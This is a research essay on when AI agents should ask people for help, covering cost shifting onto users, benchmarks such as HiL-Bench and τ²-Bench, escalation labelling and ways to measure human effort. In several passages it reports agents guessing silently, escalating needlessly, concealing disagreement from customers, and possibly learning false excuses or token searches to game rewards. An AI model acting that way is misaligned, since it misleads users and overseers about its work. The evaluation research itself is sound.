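If the assistant always asks for approval, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and seeks approval only for the newer code. The user is perfectly rational but does not know enough to judge the older code.

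The assistant could do even better by asking which version the computer runs, then running the code only if the versions match, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues show more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. Asking only for approval can therefore waste the user's effort, even when the user has the fact the agent needs.

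### When to interrupt a user

Timing also affects how much a question burdens the user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted a meeting scheduled. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar to draft an appointment, depending on which option had the highest expected value for the user.

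The utilities below are invented, but they follow the pattern Horvitz describes, in which asking the user is worse than doing what they want but better than doing something they don't want.

| | User wants a meeting scheduled | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With these values, the program should do nothing when the probability is below 29 per cent, ask between 29 and 75 per cent, and draft the appointment above that. If the user is concentrating on something else, and this lowers both values for asking by 0.1, the program should ask only between 43 and 63 per cent. At 70 per cent, it would then draft the appointment without asking, whereas before it would have asked. When questions are more disruptive, the program therefore acts without asking in more cases and also does nothing in more cases.

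Horvitz also tried to make interruptions less annoying. He timed how long people spent on a message before turning to their calendar, found that they spent longer on longer messages, and had LookOut delay its offer accordingly. If the user ignored a question, the program made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. An agent could similarly save minor questions for a natural pause, as long as its work doesn't depend on the answers.

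The weakness of this approach is that someone has to supply the utilities. LookOut came with defaults, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Most people would struggle to say whether an unwanted question has a utility of 0.6 or 0.5, and the experienced developers in METR's trial could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower. A company that pays for the agent's computing but not for its users' time also has a reason to choose defaults that favour asking. LookOut's calculation did not have this bias, because it compared outcomes by their value to the user and left out the cost of computing.

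### Hard cases

Handing a step to the user is easiest to justify when it needs a password that only the user holds, since the agent cannot continue without it. The agent could ask the user to type the password directly into the website, so that the agent never receives it. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and found that some had controls for this. OpenAI's Operator let users take over the browser, and it stopped taking its regular screenshots when it entered a "watch mode" for sensitive pages. Watch mode also required users to supervise the agent directly, so the extra privacy required some of their attention.

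If the agent finds the password in an old configuration file, it can log in, but nobody has given it permission to use that account. It should still ask, although it would carry on if it decided based on confidence alone.

It is harder to decide whether to ask the user about a file that the agent could find in ten minutes, because the answer depends on what the user is doing and what they remember. Suppose the search would use $1.50 of computing, the user's time is worth $60 an hour, and a short question takes a minute of it. If the user is busy with other work, asking costs $1 and saves $1.50 when they know where the file is, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that they know is above 67 per cent. If the user is idle until the file turns up, a good answer also saves ten minutes of their time, worth $10, so asking is worthwhile if that chance is above about 9 per cent.

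In either situation, the agent should ask whether the user knows where the file is, and search for it if they don't. Asking the user to find it would turn a one-minute question into a job of unknown length.

A user who has agreed to a budget has already given permission for purchases within it. If they have set aside $500 for travel to a conference, the agent doesn't need approval to buy a $90 train ticket. It may still need to know whether they mind leaving at six in the morning, and it can use the threshold to decide whether to ask. Feng and colleagues describe systems in which users write their own rules about when the agent must seek approval, which would suit this case well.

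A purchase the user has authorized can still be poor value, as with the bigger server. An agent might buy the first ticket it finds and overpay by $60 because comparing prices would take another ten tool calls. Advance approval saves the user an interruption, but they also lose a chance to notice the waste, so the agent should at least report what it bought and which alternatives it checked.

When a user wants to learn by doing, handing them a step can benefit them more than it costs them. Someone studying server administration may want to open the log themselves, even though the agent could do it in seconds. If the practice is worth $8 to them and their time $5, the net human cost is −$3. With the other numbers unchanged and human cost at full weight, the extended formula gives a threshold of 1.2, so the agent should hand over the step even when it is certain it could do it correctly.

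An agent should hand over a step as a learning exercise only if it has evidence that the user wants to learn, preferably because they said so. Otherwise, it could excuse almost any handoff as educational. It should choose steps that teach something, such as working out which line of the log explains the failure, and do the copying and retyping itself. The user's preference may also change. A student who wanted to learn how to fix a server will probably want the agent to fix it when a report is due in twenty minutes.

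## Tests that separate cost shifting from warranted deferral

An agent that asks a student to find the faulty line in a server log may be giving the student practice or avoiding a tool call, and the request would look the same either way. A transcript shows what the agent asked for, but not what would have happened if it hadn't asked. If an agent that shifts costs and an agent that lacks permission are equally likely to ask for the log, the request is no evidence of which one made it. A tester therefore has to change the situation or look outside the conversation to see what the agent had access to.

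| Test | If the agent is shifting costs | If the deferral is warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the person | The agent does the step about as well alone | It fails, does worse, or acts without authority |
| Make the agent's own work cheaper | Requests fall | Requests also fall where the choice was close |
| Make the user's time more expensive | Requests fall too little | Requests fall, except those for permission |
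| Check what the agent tried first | It asked without looking | It looked where it could, or had nowhere to look |
| Sort the requests by what they need from the person | Mostly work the agent could have done | Mostly private facts, decisions and physical steps |

### Removing the person

The simplest test is to run the same task with and without someone to ask. Suppose the agent asks the user to paste a log. If it opens the log itself and finds the fault when nobody is there, it did not need to ask.

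*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compared paired runs of coding agents with and without a tool called `escalate_to_human`. In 4,344 of the pairs, the agent faced a persistent barrier. Without the tool, agents collected enough evidence of the fault in 98.6 per cent of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average, but they tended to keep working. For two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, adding the tool cut the calls made after collecting that evidence from 10 or 11 to between 1.6 and 4.2. These handoffs avoided a lot of futile work, so a drop in the agent's own effort is not enough to show cost shifting.

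The study also warns that encouraging escalation can lead agents to hand over too early when a fault is recoverable. Recoverable faults are better for detecting cost shifting, because an agent that repairs them alone but escalates them when given an escalation tool did not need the person. The test works only on models that use the tool, since a model that never asks for help would pass even if it guessed badly. The Qwen3-Coder models in the study largely ignored the tool.

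A tester can also block only one way of getting human help. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which evaluates voice agents, can make its simulated callers politely decline a transfer to a person. The caller lets the voice agent try another way, or ends the call if the agent cannot proceed. If the agent solves the problem after the refusal, the transfer it proposed was probably unnecessary.

This test doesn't show whether an agent was allowed to act as it did. An agent working alone might finish the task by buying the bigger server without approval, which shows only that it was able to buy it. The tester also has to check the agent's actions against its permissions.

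Asking the user can be warranted even when the agent could succeed without asking. An agent might find a file after a $30 search when the user could have named the folder in a minute. The tester should therefore compare the total money and time spent in the two runs, including the user's time, as well as their success rates.

### Estimating μ from two price changes

Changing prices can show how much weight the agent gives to the user's time. Under the extended threshold rule, the agent hands over a step when its confidence is below

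$$p^* = 1 - \frac{\mu c_l - c_a}{c_w}$$

where $c_a$ is what the agent would spend on the step, $c_l$ is the value of the person's labour and $c_w$ is the cost of an error. The threshold responds to the two prices as follows:

$$\frac{\partial p^*}{\partial c_a} = \frac{1}{c_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial p^*}{\partial c_l} = -\frac{\mu}{c_w}$$

Dividing the size of the second response by that of the first gives μ. The cost of an error cancels, which helps because nobody knows how much weight a given model gives it. The person's reliability and any extra cost of acting without permission also don't affect the ratio if they stay constant, because they shift the threshold by a fixed amount.

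A tester starts with the same invented prices as before: $20 for an error, $1 for the agent's work and $5 for the user's labour. The tester measures the thresholds of two agents, then raises one price at a time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the original prices | 80% | 92.5% |
| Threshold when the agent's cost is $2 | 85% | 97.5% |
| Threshold when the user's cost is $7 | 70% | 87.5% |
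| Change per extra dollar of the agent's cost | +5 points | +5 points |
| Change per extra dollar of the user's cost | −5 points | −2.5 points |
| Estimate of μ | 1 | 0.5 |

Both agents increase their handoffs by the same amount when their own work becomes more expensive. Agent A is right to do so, since the extra dollar is a real cost that a handoff avoids. A tester who changed only the agent's costs could not tell the two apart. The tester also has to make the user's time more expensive, because agent B responds to that change only half as strongly as it should.

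To find each threshold, the tester can vary how likely the agent is to be right and find the probability at which it hands over half the time, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did with their statistical hints. This takes a lot of data, because the estimate is a ratio of small differences. If each threshold had a standard error of 1 percentage point, the estimate for agent B would have a standard error of about 0.24. Bigger price changes would make the estimate more precise, but agent B's threshold reaches 100 per cent once its own cost is $2.50, so further increases would have no visible effect.

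The tester also has to decide how to vary the costs. Stating them in the prompt is easy, but this partly tests whether the model can do the calculation. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told one model the costs, it barely improved unless they also let it reason first. Stated costs might have no effect on a habit that an agent acquired in training.

Changing the work itself is more realistic. The log could be one command away in some runs and ten in others, and the user could mention that they already have it open. The agent has to be able to notice the difference, but its chance of success has to stay the same, because a longer search that is more likely to go wrong would give it a legitimate reason to ask.

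Some agents will ask for the log whatever the price, so both responses are zero and the ratio is undefined. The requests may still waste the user's time, but no value of μ describes this habit. An estimate above 1 would suggest the opposite problem, that the agent is so reluctant to bother the user that it may guess without saying so.

### What the agent tried and what it asked for

A log of the agent's actions can show whether it looked for an answer before asking. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) describes an airline agent that repeatedly asked a customer for a friend's date of birth, although it had already retrieved the customer's profile, which contained the date. The booking got stuck. The agent saved no work by asking, since the answer was already in its context, so this looks like an oversight rather than cost shifting.

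An agent may have a good reason to ask without looking first. For example, no search of a company's files would reveal which of two hotels the user prefers. But exploring first often helps an agent work out what to ask. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with missing facts that it could ask about. When they took away its tools for inspecting the database, the share of missing facts it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent.

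A record of earlier attempts is also easy to fake. If a developer rewarded agents for searching before they asked, an agent could learn to open one irrelevant file and then ask anyway. The reviewer would have to judge whether the search had a reasonable chance of success, which requires knowing where the answer was.

It helps to sort an agent's requests by whether they ask a person for information, authority or labour, because some are easier to justify than others. If the agent asks for information, the tester can check whether the answer was in something the agent had permission to read. If it asks for authority, the tester can check the company's rules. Unless the job needs hands or a login that the agent doesn't have, requests for labour deserve the most suspicion, because the person may be contributing only effort.

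The wording of a request can hide which kind of help the agent wants. "Did last night's backup finish?" sounds like a question of fact, but a user who doesn't know has to log in and check. Reviewers should sort requests by what the person must do to answer, much as Sun and colleagues' simulated user graded questions by effort. These categories don't settle whether a request was worth making, because even a request for pure labour, such as retyping a short code from a phone, may save the agent an hour.

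### HiL-Bench and the questions agents fail to ask

HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI released in April 2026, is probably the largest test of whether agents ask the right questions. Half of its 300 tasks are software repairs, and half are questions that the agent must answer by querying a database. All the tasks were well specified until annotators removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each, creating 1,131 gaps that the researchers call blockers.

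In HiL-Bench, 42 per cent of the gaps are missing information, as when a task asks about "quick pit stops" without defining quick. Another 36 per cent are ambiguous requests, and the rest are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones. An agent usually discovers the gaps only after it has started work, and it cannot look up the answers or realistically guess them. A task qualified only if reference models failed it at least 95 per cent of the time without help, so the selection process itself tested what happens when the person is removed.

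The agent can put questions to a tool called `ask_human`. A language model compares each question with a hidden list of blockers, then returns either the missing information or the words "irrelevant question". *Question precision* is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real blocker, and *blocker recall* is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

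$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low, and an agent cannot score well by asking about everything. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of 8 per cent, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5 per cent.

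The table below gives the results for the four models in the main experiment. The pass rate is the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Pass rate with all information | Pass rate with `ask_human` | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
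| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

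Recall ranged from 14 to 61 per cent, so these agents mostly asked too few of the questions that mattered. One missed blocker is enough to fail a task. An agent that independently finds each of four blockers with a probability of 61 per cent finds all four in only 14 per cent of attempts.

Silent guessing was therefore a much bigger problem than needless requests, especially for GPT-5.3-Codex, which asked 1 question per database task and 1.5 per software task. Some models also asked needless questions. Gemini asked 6.6 per database task, which had about four blockers, and nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant.

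The GPT models used the fewest tokens and asked the fewest questions. If economical agents tended to push work onto people, we might expect these models to ask the most. The pattern looks more like silent guessing than cost shifting, but it is weak evidence about cost penalties because it comes from four models whose makers trained them differently.

Newer models do better, though Claude Opus 4.7 barely improved on its predecessor. In the full results, GPT-5.5 had a recall of 53 per cent across both kinds of task, an Ask-F1 of 53 per cent and a pass rate of 29 per cent. A more recent leaderboard from Scale Labs lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, MuseSpark 1.3 at 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. These scores are well above GPT-5.5's, whether they are pass rates or Ask-F1. The finding that agents ask too little may therefore be out of date for the best models.

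The two measures can also diverge. Scale Labs explains that an agent may notice the gaps but still fail to turn the answers into a correct solution. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4 had a higher Ask-F1 than Opus 4.6 but solved far fewer tasks.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions, and its pass rate also rose, although they did not reward it for solving the task. They trained on 120 tasks of each kind, in separate runs, and tested on 30 others. A pass rate from 30 tasks has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

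That reward favoured asking questions. In a typical task, a relevant question added about 0.27 to the final reward on top of its 0.3 bonus, while a miss incurred a 0.1 penalty. Asking therefore raised the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a new blocker was above about 15 per cent. This suits a model that asks too little, but a real user might lose patience with an agent that asked six or seven questions for each useful one.

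Ask-F1 measures whether a question was needed but not how much work it takes to answer. "Which time zone should the report use?" and "Which of last year's 400 invoices did you dispute?" would each count as one relevant question if they matched a blocker. The tool answers both immediately, while a real user might need an afternoon for the second. The tool also resolves at most one blocker per question, so an agent that combined four questions in one message to interrupt the user less would have to ask again.

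HiL-Bench also can't reveal much about cost shifting, because the tool that answers the agent's questions returns "irrelevant question" if the agent asks for the contents of a file it could open itself. A test for cost shifting needs a person who would fetch the file when asked.

### Labels for needless transfers

Customer-service evaluations increasingly label transfers to staff that the agent should have avoided. Kantharuban and Mueller call this "unnecessary escalation" and apply the term when an agent passes on a request that it could have completed or refused itself. In one of their examples, a customer wanted a refund as a gift card after the agent had submitted an exchange. The agent correctly explained that this was impossible. When the customer objected, the agent transferred them to a person instead of repeating the policy or closing the request.

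GPT-5.6 Terra read each failed conversation and labeled it with a proposed main cause. A researcher then reviewed three batches of 100, revising the categories after each, and changed only one label in the last batch. The researcher could see the model's answer, so two people working independently would probably agree less often. The labels also cover only failed conversations, so they miss needless transfers in conversations that counted as successes.

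Kantharuban and Mueller compared simulated customers with real people who had used the same agent, and found that the mix of failures differed, including the share of unnecessary escalations. A developer who estimates unnecessary escalations from simulations alone could therefore get the rate wrong.

Other evaluations define the problem differently. *MM-tau-p$^2$* (2026) scores whether a transfer was necessary. The escalation rubric in *AutoMetrics* (2025), a system that generates evaluation criteria automatically, gives the lowest scores to agents that fail to transfer when policy requires it. It mentions needless transfers for minor issues only as an example of the errors that earn a middling 3. An agent that transfers too readily would therefore lose fewer points than one that never transfers, which makes sense for safety but gives little protection to the staff who receive the extra cases.

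Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a stricter rule, under which an agent should escalate when the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, and not before. They built a set of 371 support conversations, each labelled by whether the agent's last reply followed this rule, and tested how well language models could reproduce the labels.

| Automatic judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
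| GPT-5.4-nano with the policy in its prompt | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano running a SCOPE program | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash running a SCOPE program | 91% |

A SCOPE program breaks the policy into narrow questions for a model and combines the answers with ordinary code. Even the best judge misjudged one conversation in eleven, although the rule only requires counting. If 5 per cent of an agent's transfers were needless and a judge classified both needless and warranted transfers correctly 91 per cent of the time, only about 35 per cent of the transfers it flagged would be needless. A company could still use such labels to compare two versions of an agent, but it should have people check individual cases.

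The rule also doesn't reliably show whether the person was needed. An agent that could have solved the problem at the first request might ignore it twice and then escalate "correctly" at the third. These labels can identify needless handoffs, but none records what the transfer saved the agent or how much work it gave the employee, so they don't show whether the agent shifted costs.

### Rival explanations

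A needless request can have many causes besides a cost penalty. Missing permissions are the easiest to check, because a tester can grant access and see whether the requests stop. If an agent has access but cannot do the step reliably, its success rate should fall when nobody is available to help, and giving it a better tool should reduce its requests.

Caution is harder to recognise. People who rate a model's answers may prefer it to ask before it deletes something, and the model may then also ask before harmless steps. Cursor's model learned to ask questions because it lost reward for bad edits. An agent that asks out of caution would probably ask more as the risk of damage rises, even if the task takes it the same amount of work. A cost-shifting agent would probably also ask the user to do long, safe jobs, such as reading a folder of old reports.

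A company may also instruct its agent to confirm every purchase or keep the user involved, and the user may never see those instructions. Two products that run the same model can therefore behave very differently. A tester with access to the instructions can remove them and rerun the same tasks.

Users sometimes push the agent into a handoff. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the *XY problem*, where someone asks for help with their attempted solution instead of their real problem. It added plausible but wrong suggestions to tasks from six benchmarks and tested five models. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4 to 36.0 per cent.

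In the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, the simulated customer's wrong suggestion was often a transfer to a human agent. The customer said a transfer would solve everything, though the correct solution didn't involve one. In the remaining tasks, the customer suggested turning off international roaming.

| Model | Telecom score without a suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 94.7 |
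| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.1 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.5 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.7 | 76.3 |

If the agent disagreed with these customers, they accepted its advice. When Wu and colleagues made the customers insist until the agent explained why their suggestion would not help, the three Gemini models they tested did slightly worse still on telecom. In an airline conversation, a customer demanded compensation for a flight that had landed, asked whether the agent was calling them a liar and told it to fetch a supervisor. The agent recognized that the policy ruled out compensation but transferred the customer anyway.

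Across the benchmarks, agents took nearly the same number of turns with the wrong suggestion as without it, so following bad advice did not generally shorten their work. A reviewer who saw only the transfer might still suspect the agent of avoiding work. A general warning about misleading suggestions, with no further training, reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's relative loss on τ²-Bench from 26.5 to 7.3 per cent. To rule out pressure from the user, a tester can repeat the task with a customer who has no opinion about how to solve it.

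None of these tests on a finished agent can show that a cost penalty caused its behaviour. Even an agent with a μ of 0.2 might have learned to undervalue people's time from its original training text. To attribute the behaviour to the penalty, researchers would have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without it.

Asking the agent why it made a request is an unreliable test. In the τ²-Bench conversations, Wu and colleagues compared the agents' private reasoning with what they told the customer. The agents recognised the flaw in the suggestion, or the policy against it, in 92 per cent of conversations on average, but the three Gemini models expressed no disagreement to the customer in 23 to 34 per cent of those cases. Agents working on software tasks sometimes described the user's mistaken idea as their own hypothesis.

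Training could make an agent's stated reasons even less reliable. If users comply more readily when an agent says "I can't access that for security reasons", reinforcement learning may make the agent more likely to make the request and give that reason, whether or not it is true. A tester can treat the explanation as a prediction and check it. If the agent says it can't read the log, the tester can check its permissions, grant access if necessary, and see whether it asks again.

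## Measuring human effort and charging the agent for it

A test can show that an agent didn't need to ask for the server log, but not how much work the request caused. A developer who wants the reward to reflect that work has to quantify it. Researchers have proposed several measures, but most are calculated from the transcript, which omits whatever the user did outside the conversation.

### Tokens as a stand-in for effort

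Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, estimate the effort of a session from its length:

$$C = \text{user tokens} + 0.5 \times \text{agent tokens}$$

User tokens stand for writing and agent tokens for reading, which gets half the weight because it is usually faster. The researchers then set this cost against the quality of the result:

$$P = z(Q) - z(C)$$

Here $Q$ is a language model's grade for the finished work, and $z$ converts each figure into standard deviations above or below the average for that task.

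They applied the formula to 184 sessions in which people planned trips, analysed tables or summarised research with an agent, and to 42 in which people made charts with GPT-5.1. Travel plans with the top quality rating took from 854 to 60,324 weighted tokens, a 70-fold range that a success rate would not show.

Longer sessions tended to produce better work when people summarised research (a correlation of 0.55) but worse work in the charting task (−0.48). Penalising the agent equally for length in every task would therefore discourage useful discussion in some of them. Users' own ratings could not replace a measure of effort, because among charting sessions of similar quality, participants felt more confident in their work after the sessions that took more effort.

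In the quarter of sessions with the highest $P$, agents asked probing questions in 44 per cent of their turns, compared with 27 per cent in the lowest quarter. Users had to repair misunderstandings 0.22 times per session in the highest quarter and 0.83 times in the lowest. Imai and colleagues conclude that early questions from the agent reduce the repairs users must make later. That is plausible, but $P$ already penalizes longer sessions, so the lowest quarter would contain more of almost everything users do, including repairs.

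Token counts are a poor measure of a user's effort when the user does something other than read and write. In the invented examples below, each of the agent's first two requests is 40 tokens long.

| What the user does | Time | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in to the server, finds the log and pastes 3,000 tokens of it | 6 minutes | 3,020 |
| Phones a supplier, then types "done" | 60 minutes | 21 |
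| Reads a 2,000-token plan, then types "yes" | 6 minutes | 1,001 |

By this measure, pasting the log takes about 144 times as much effort as the phone call.

### What a person's help is worth to the agent

Some researchers measure what an instruction achieves instead of how long it is. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Tasks to Turns*, save the state of a task just before a human instruction (point A) and again after the agent has acted on it (point B). They let an agent finish the task alone from each point and compare the results:

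$$\Delta Q = Q_B - Q_A, \qquad R = \frac{T_B}{T_A}$$

$Q$ is the quality of the finished work and $T$ is the number of tokens the agent needs to finish. An $R$ of 0.5 means half as much work remains.

The researchers made 506 valid comparisons in 85 sessions based on real users' messages, and 409 ended with the same quality from both points. Even then, the amount of remaining work could differ a lot. In a code-repair setting with simulated guidance, finishing from point B took over a fifth fewer tokens in 63 per cent of the equal-quality comparisons and over a fifth more in 20 per cent. In one of the mathematics settings, the shares were 11 and 55 per cent. The agent also works between the two points, so $R$ does not isolate the effect of the instruction.

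This method estimates how much work the user's help saved the agent, but it doesn't measure the user's time. A pasted log would score well because quality stays the same and the agent has less left to do. If a researcher also timed the user, they could compare the two figures to judge whether the saving was worth the effort.

*JarvisBench* divides the gain in an agent's score by the number of times its user had to give a judgement:

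$$\text{Efficiency} = \frac{\bar{S}_{\text{with requests}} - \bar{S}_{\text{without}}}{100\,\bar{N}}$$

Claude Opus 4.8 carried out ten projects while a second model decided when to consult a simulated user. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second model, scores rose by 28.2 points with an average of 1.0 request per project ($\bar{N}$), an efficiency of 0.28. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, scores rose by 12.4 points with an average of 0.3 requests, an efficiency of 0.41.

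DeepSeek was more efficient, but its projects scored about 16 points lower. If the 0.7 extra requests account for that difference, each one added about 23 points, which most users would think worth a quick answer. Averaging per request favours an assistant that asks only its best question.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, plot the quality of the work against the user's effort over a whole session, an approach they call collaborative effort scaling. In their experiment, effort is the number of rounds between the agent and a simulated user planning a trip. They also estimate what happens if the user gives up:

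$$D_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(U_{i,\tau} - U_{i,\text{end}}\right)$$

$U_{i,\text{end}}$ is the score of plan $i$ at the end of the session, and $U_{i,\tau}$ is its score if the user leaves after $\tau$ rounds without satisfactory progress.

Quality levelled off after about five rounds with all four models. Claude Sonnet 4 reached practically the same best score with and without an extra step for deciding whether to consult the user (0.681 and 0.680). But an impatient user would have lost 35 per cent of the final score with the extra step and 21 per cent without it. These losses reflect a burden on the user that a count of requests would not show. However, GPT-4o played the user and rated its own satisfaction, so the results do not measure a real person's patience. The models are also old now.

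### Costs that OpenClaw users reported

People who use agents every day also mention costs that none of these formulas include. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. A language model labelled each post by what mattered to its author, which part of the agent was involved, and whether the author got what they wanted.

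Some of the costs were financial. One user found that they were paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled. Others complained about interruptions. One user's computer kept requesting permission for things they had already told the agent to do, and another user had to keep a browser window open and authorise every step by hand because the approval dialogs never appeared.

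Granting access could feel like a cost even when nothing had gone wrong. One person considering OpenClaw for their business was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Ma and colleagues argue that, for users like this, the access is itself a cost that lasts as long as the agent holds it. A count of tokens, requests or minutes would miss that worry and record, at most, the second it takes to click and grant access.

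Users got what they wanted in 68 per cent of posts about whether the agent completed its task, but in only 29 per cent of posts about the work of supervising it and 11 per cent of posts about risk. The study gives some evidence of what kinds of burden users notice, but its figures don't show how often OpenClaw burdens them, because people mostly write about risk when something worries them, and one person may have written many posts.

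It also suggests that supervision can take less effort than the approval requests imply. Users preferred setting limits before the agent started, or checking its work afterwards, to answering questions in the middle of a task. One user kept a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human", and otherwise left the agent alone.

### Prices and budgets

A developer could charge the agent a fixed amount for each request, charge more for requests that take more effort, or limit the number of requests.

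A fixed price is the easiest to apply because the developer only has to count. *Ask Less, Ask Better* adds surcharges to such a price in order to compare agents, though not to train them:

$$A = \sum_{q}\left[1 + e(q) + w(q)\right]$$

A language model gives each question $q$ two scores from 0 to 1. The score $e$ is high if the question is hard to read, and $w$ is high if it was not worth asking, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. When two conversations had the same number of questions, people who saw a difference in effort agreed with the formula 75 per cent of the time about which took more. But $e$ mostly reflects the wording, so "Please phone the supplier and ask where our order is" would get a low score because it is short and clear, even though making the call takes effort.

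Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, put a price on estimated effort. Their agent, REVOIR, imagines several things the user might mean and simulates the answer each version of the user would give. It then estimates how much better it could do with the answer, and asks only if

$$\text{value after the answer} - C_{\text{read}} - C_{\text{write}} > \text{value of acting now}$$

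The two costs, which users can set, represent the user's effort in reading the question and writing a reply. On a household planning benchmark, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of a simulated user's preferences. A model trained for the task satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer with little effort, REVOIR often chose to act first and wait for the correction.

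Estimating the effort is harder when the user has to do something by hand. Hu, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Task Completion*, 2026) timed six people from the first screen of a text-based program until they first submitted their task as finished, and counted the keys they pressed. They also had agents do the same 84 tasks. Agents and people often succeeded at different tasks, but tasks that took agents more reasoning and more keystrokes also tended to be more work for people. A developer might therefore use an agent to rank tasks by difficulty, then time some people doing them to convert the ranking into minutes.

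### A budget for requesting help

In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked out how an agent should use a limited number of requests for help. A small model carried out household tasks in a simulated home, and a second model decided at each step whether to request help. The help came from a stronger model or from a search over possible actions, not from a person.

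The method turns the budget into a price. The helper earns 1 for success and pays $r$ for each request, so the value of being in situation $s$ is

$$V_s = S_s - r M_s$$

where $S_s$ is the expected success and $M_s$ is the expected number of requests from there on. Requesting help is worthwhile when the extra success exceeds $r$ times the extra requests, including later ones that the help may make necessary.

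The researchers first collected attempts in which help arrived at random. From these they estimated how each action changed the situation and how likely success was afterwards. Calculating the best policy for any given $r$ then took minutes and required no more help, so they could adjust $r$ until the expected number of requests fitted the budget. They then trained the helper to imitate that policy. The table shows the results on the harder tasks, with a stronger model providing the help.

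| When the agent gets help | Success | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 |
| At a random 10% of steps | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| When a step looks difficult | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| Trained helper, high price | 47.5% | 0.4 |
| Trained helper, medium price | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| Trained helper, low price | 60.0% | 2.2 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |

At the medium penalty for requests, the helper nearly matched constant assistance with about an eighth of the requests. Asking whenever a step looked difficult did worse, because the small model took back over as soon as the difficulty passed and soon got stuck again.

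With only 40 test tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. The budget was also only an average, and it was sometimes inaccurate. At the low price, the calculation predicted 1.1 requests per task, but the helper made 2.2. Such an overrun would matter more if each request interrupted a person.

Later studies involved people or simulations of them. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that decides when a robot should alert its human supervisor, using records of when past interventions had helped. In live missions, the policy reduced unnecessary alerts and made exploration more efficient. It gave novice supervisors more support without worsening experts' performance.

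*Ask Less, Ask Better* tested firm limits on how many questions agents could ask in customer service. Without a limit, eight models asked a simulated customer an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions cut the attention cost $A$ by 36 to 73 per cent, and agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of their task reward. Asking more questions does not always help. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, success was highest at intermediate limits and levelled off or fell at higher ones.

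*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) replaces each budget in its calculations with a *shadow price*, the reward to subtract per unit used so that the agent stays within the budget. A price lets the agent ask five questions on a hard task and none on an easy one, which a firm limit can't do. But a firm limit protects the user from a twentieth question even if the developer has set the price too low.

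### What price would stop the request for the log?

In the log example, asking the user saves the agent 35 cents but takes six minutes of the user's time, worth $6. Asking would score worse than reading the log if the agent were charged more than 35 cents per request, or more than 5.8 cents per minute of the user's effort. The per-minute threshold equals $3.50 an hour, far less than the $60 an hour the user's time is worth. The two kinds of charge have the same effect on this request but very different effects on others.

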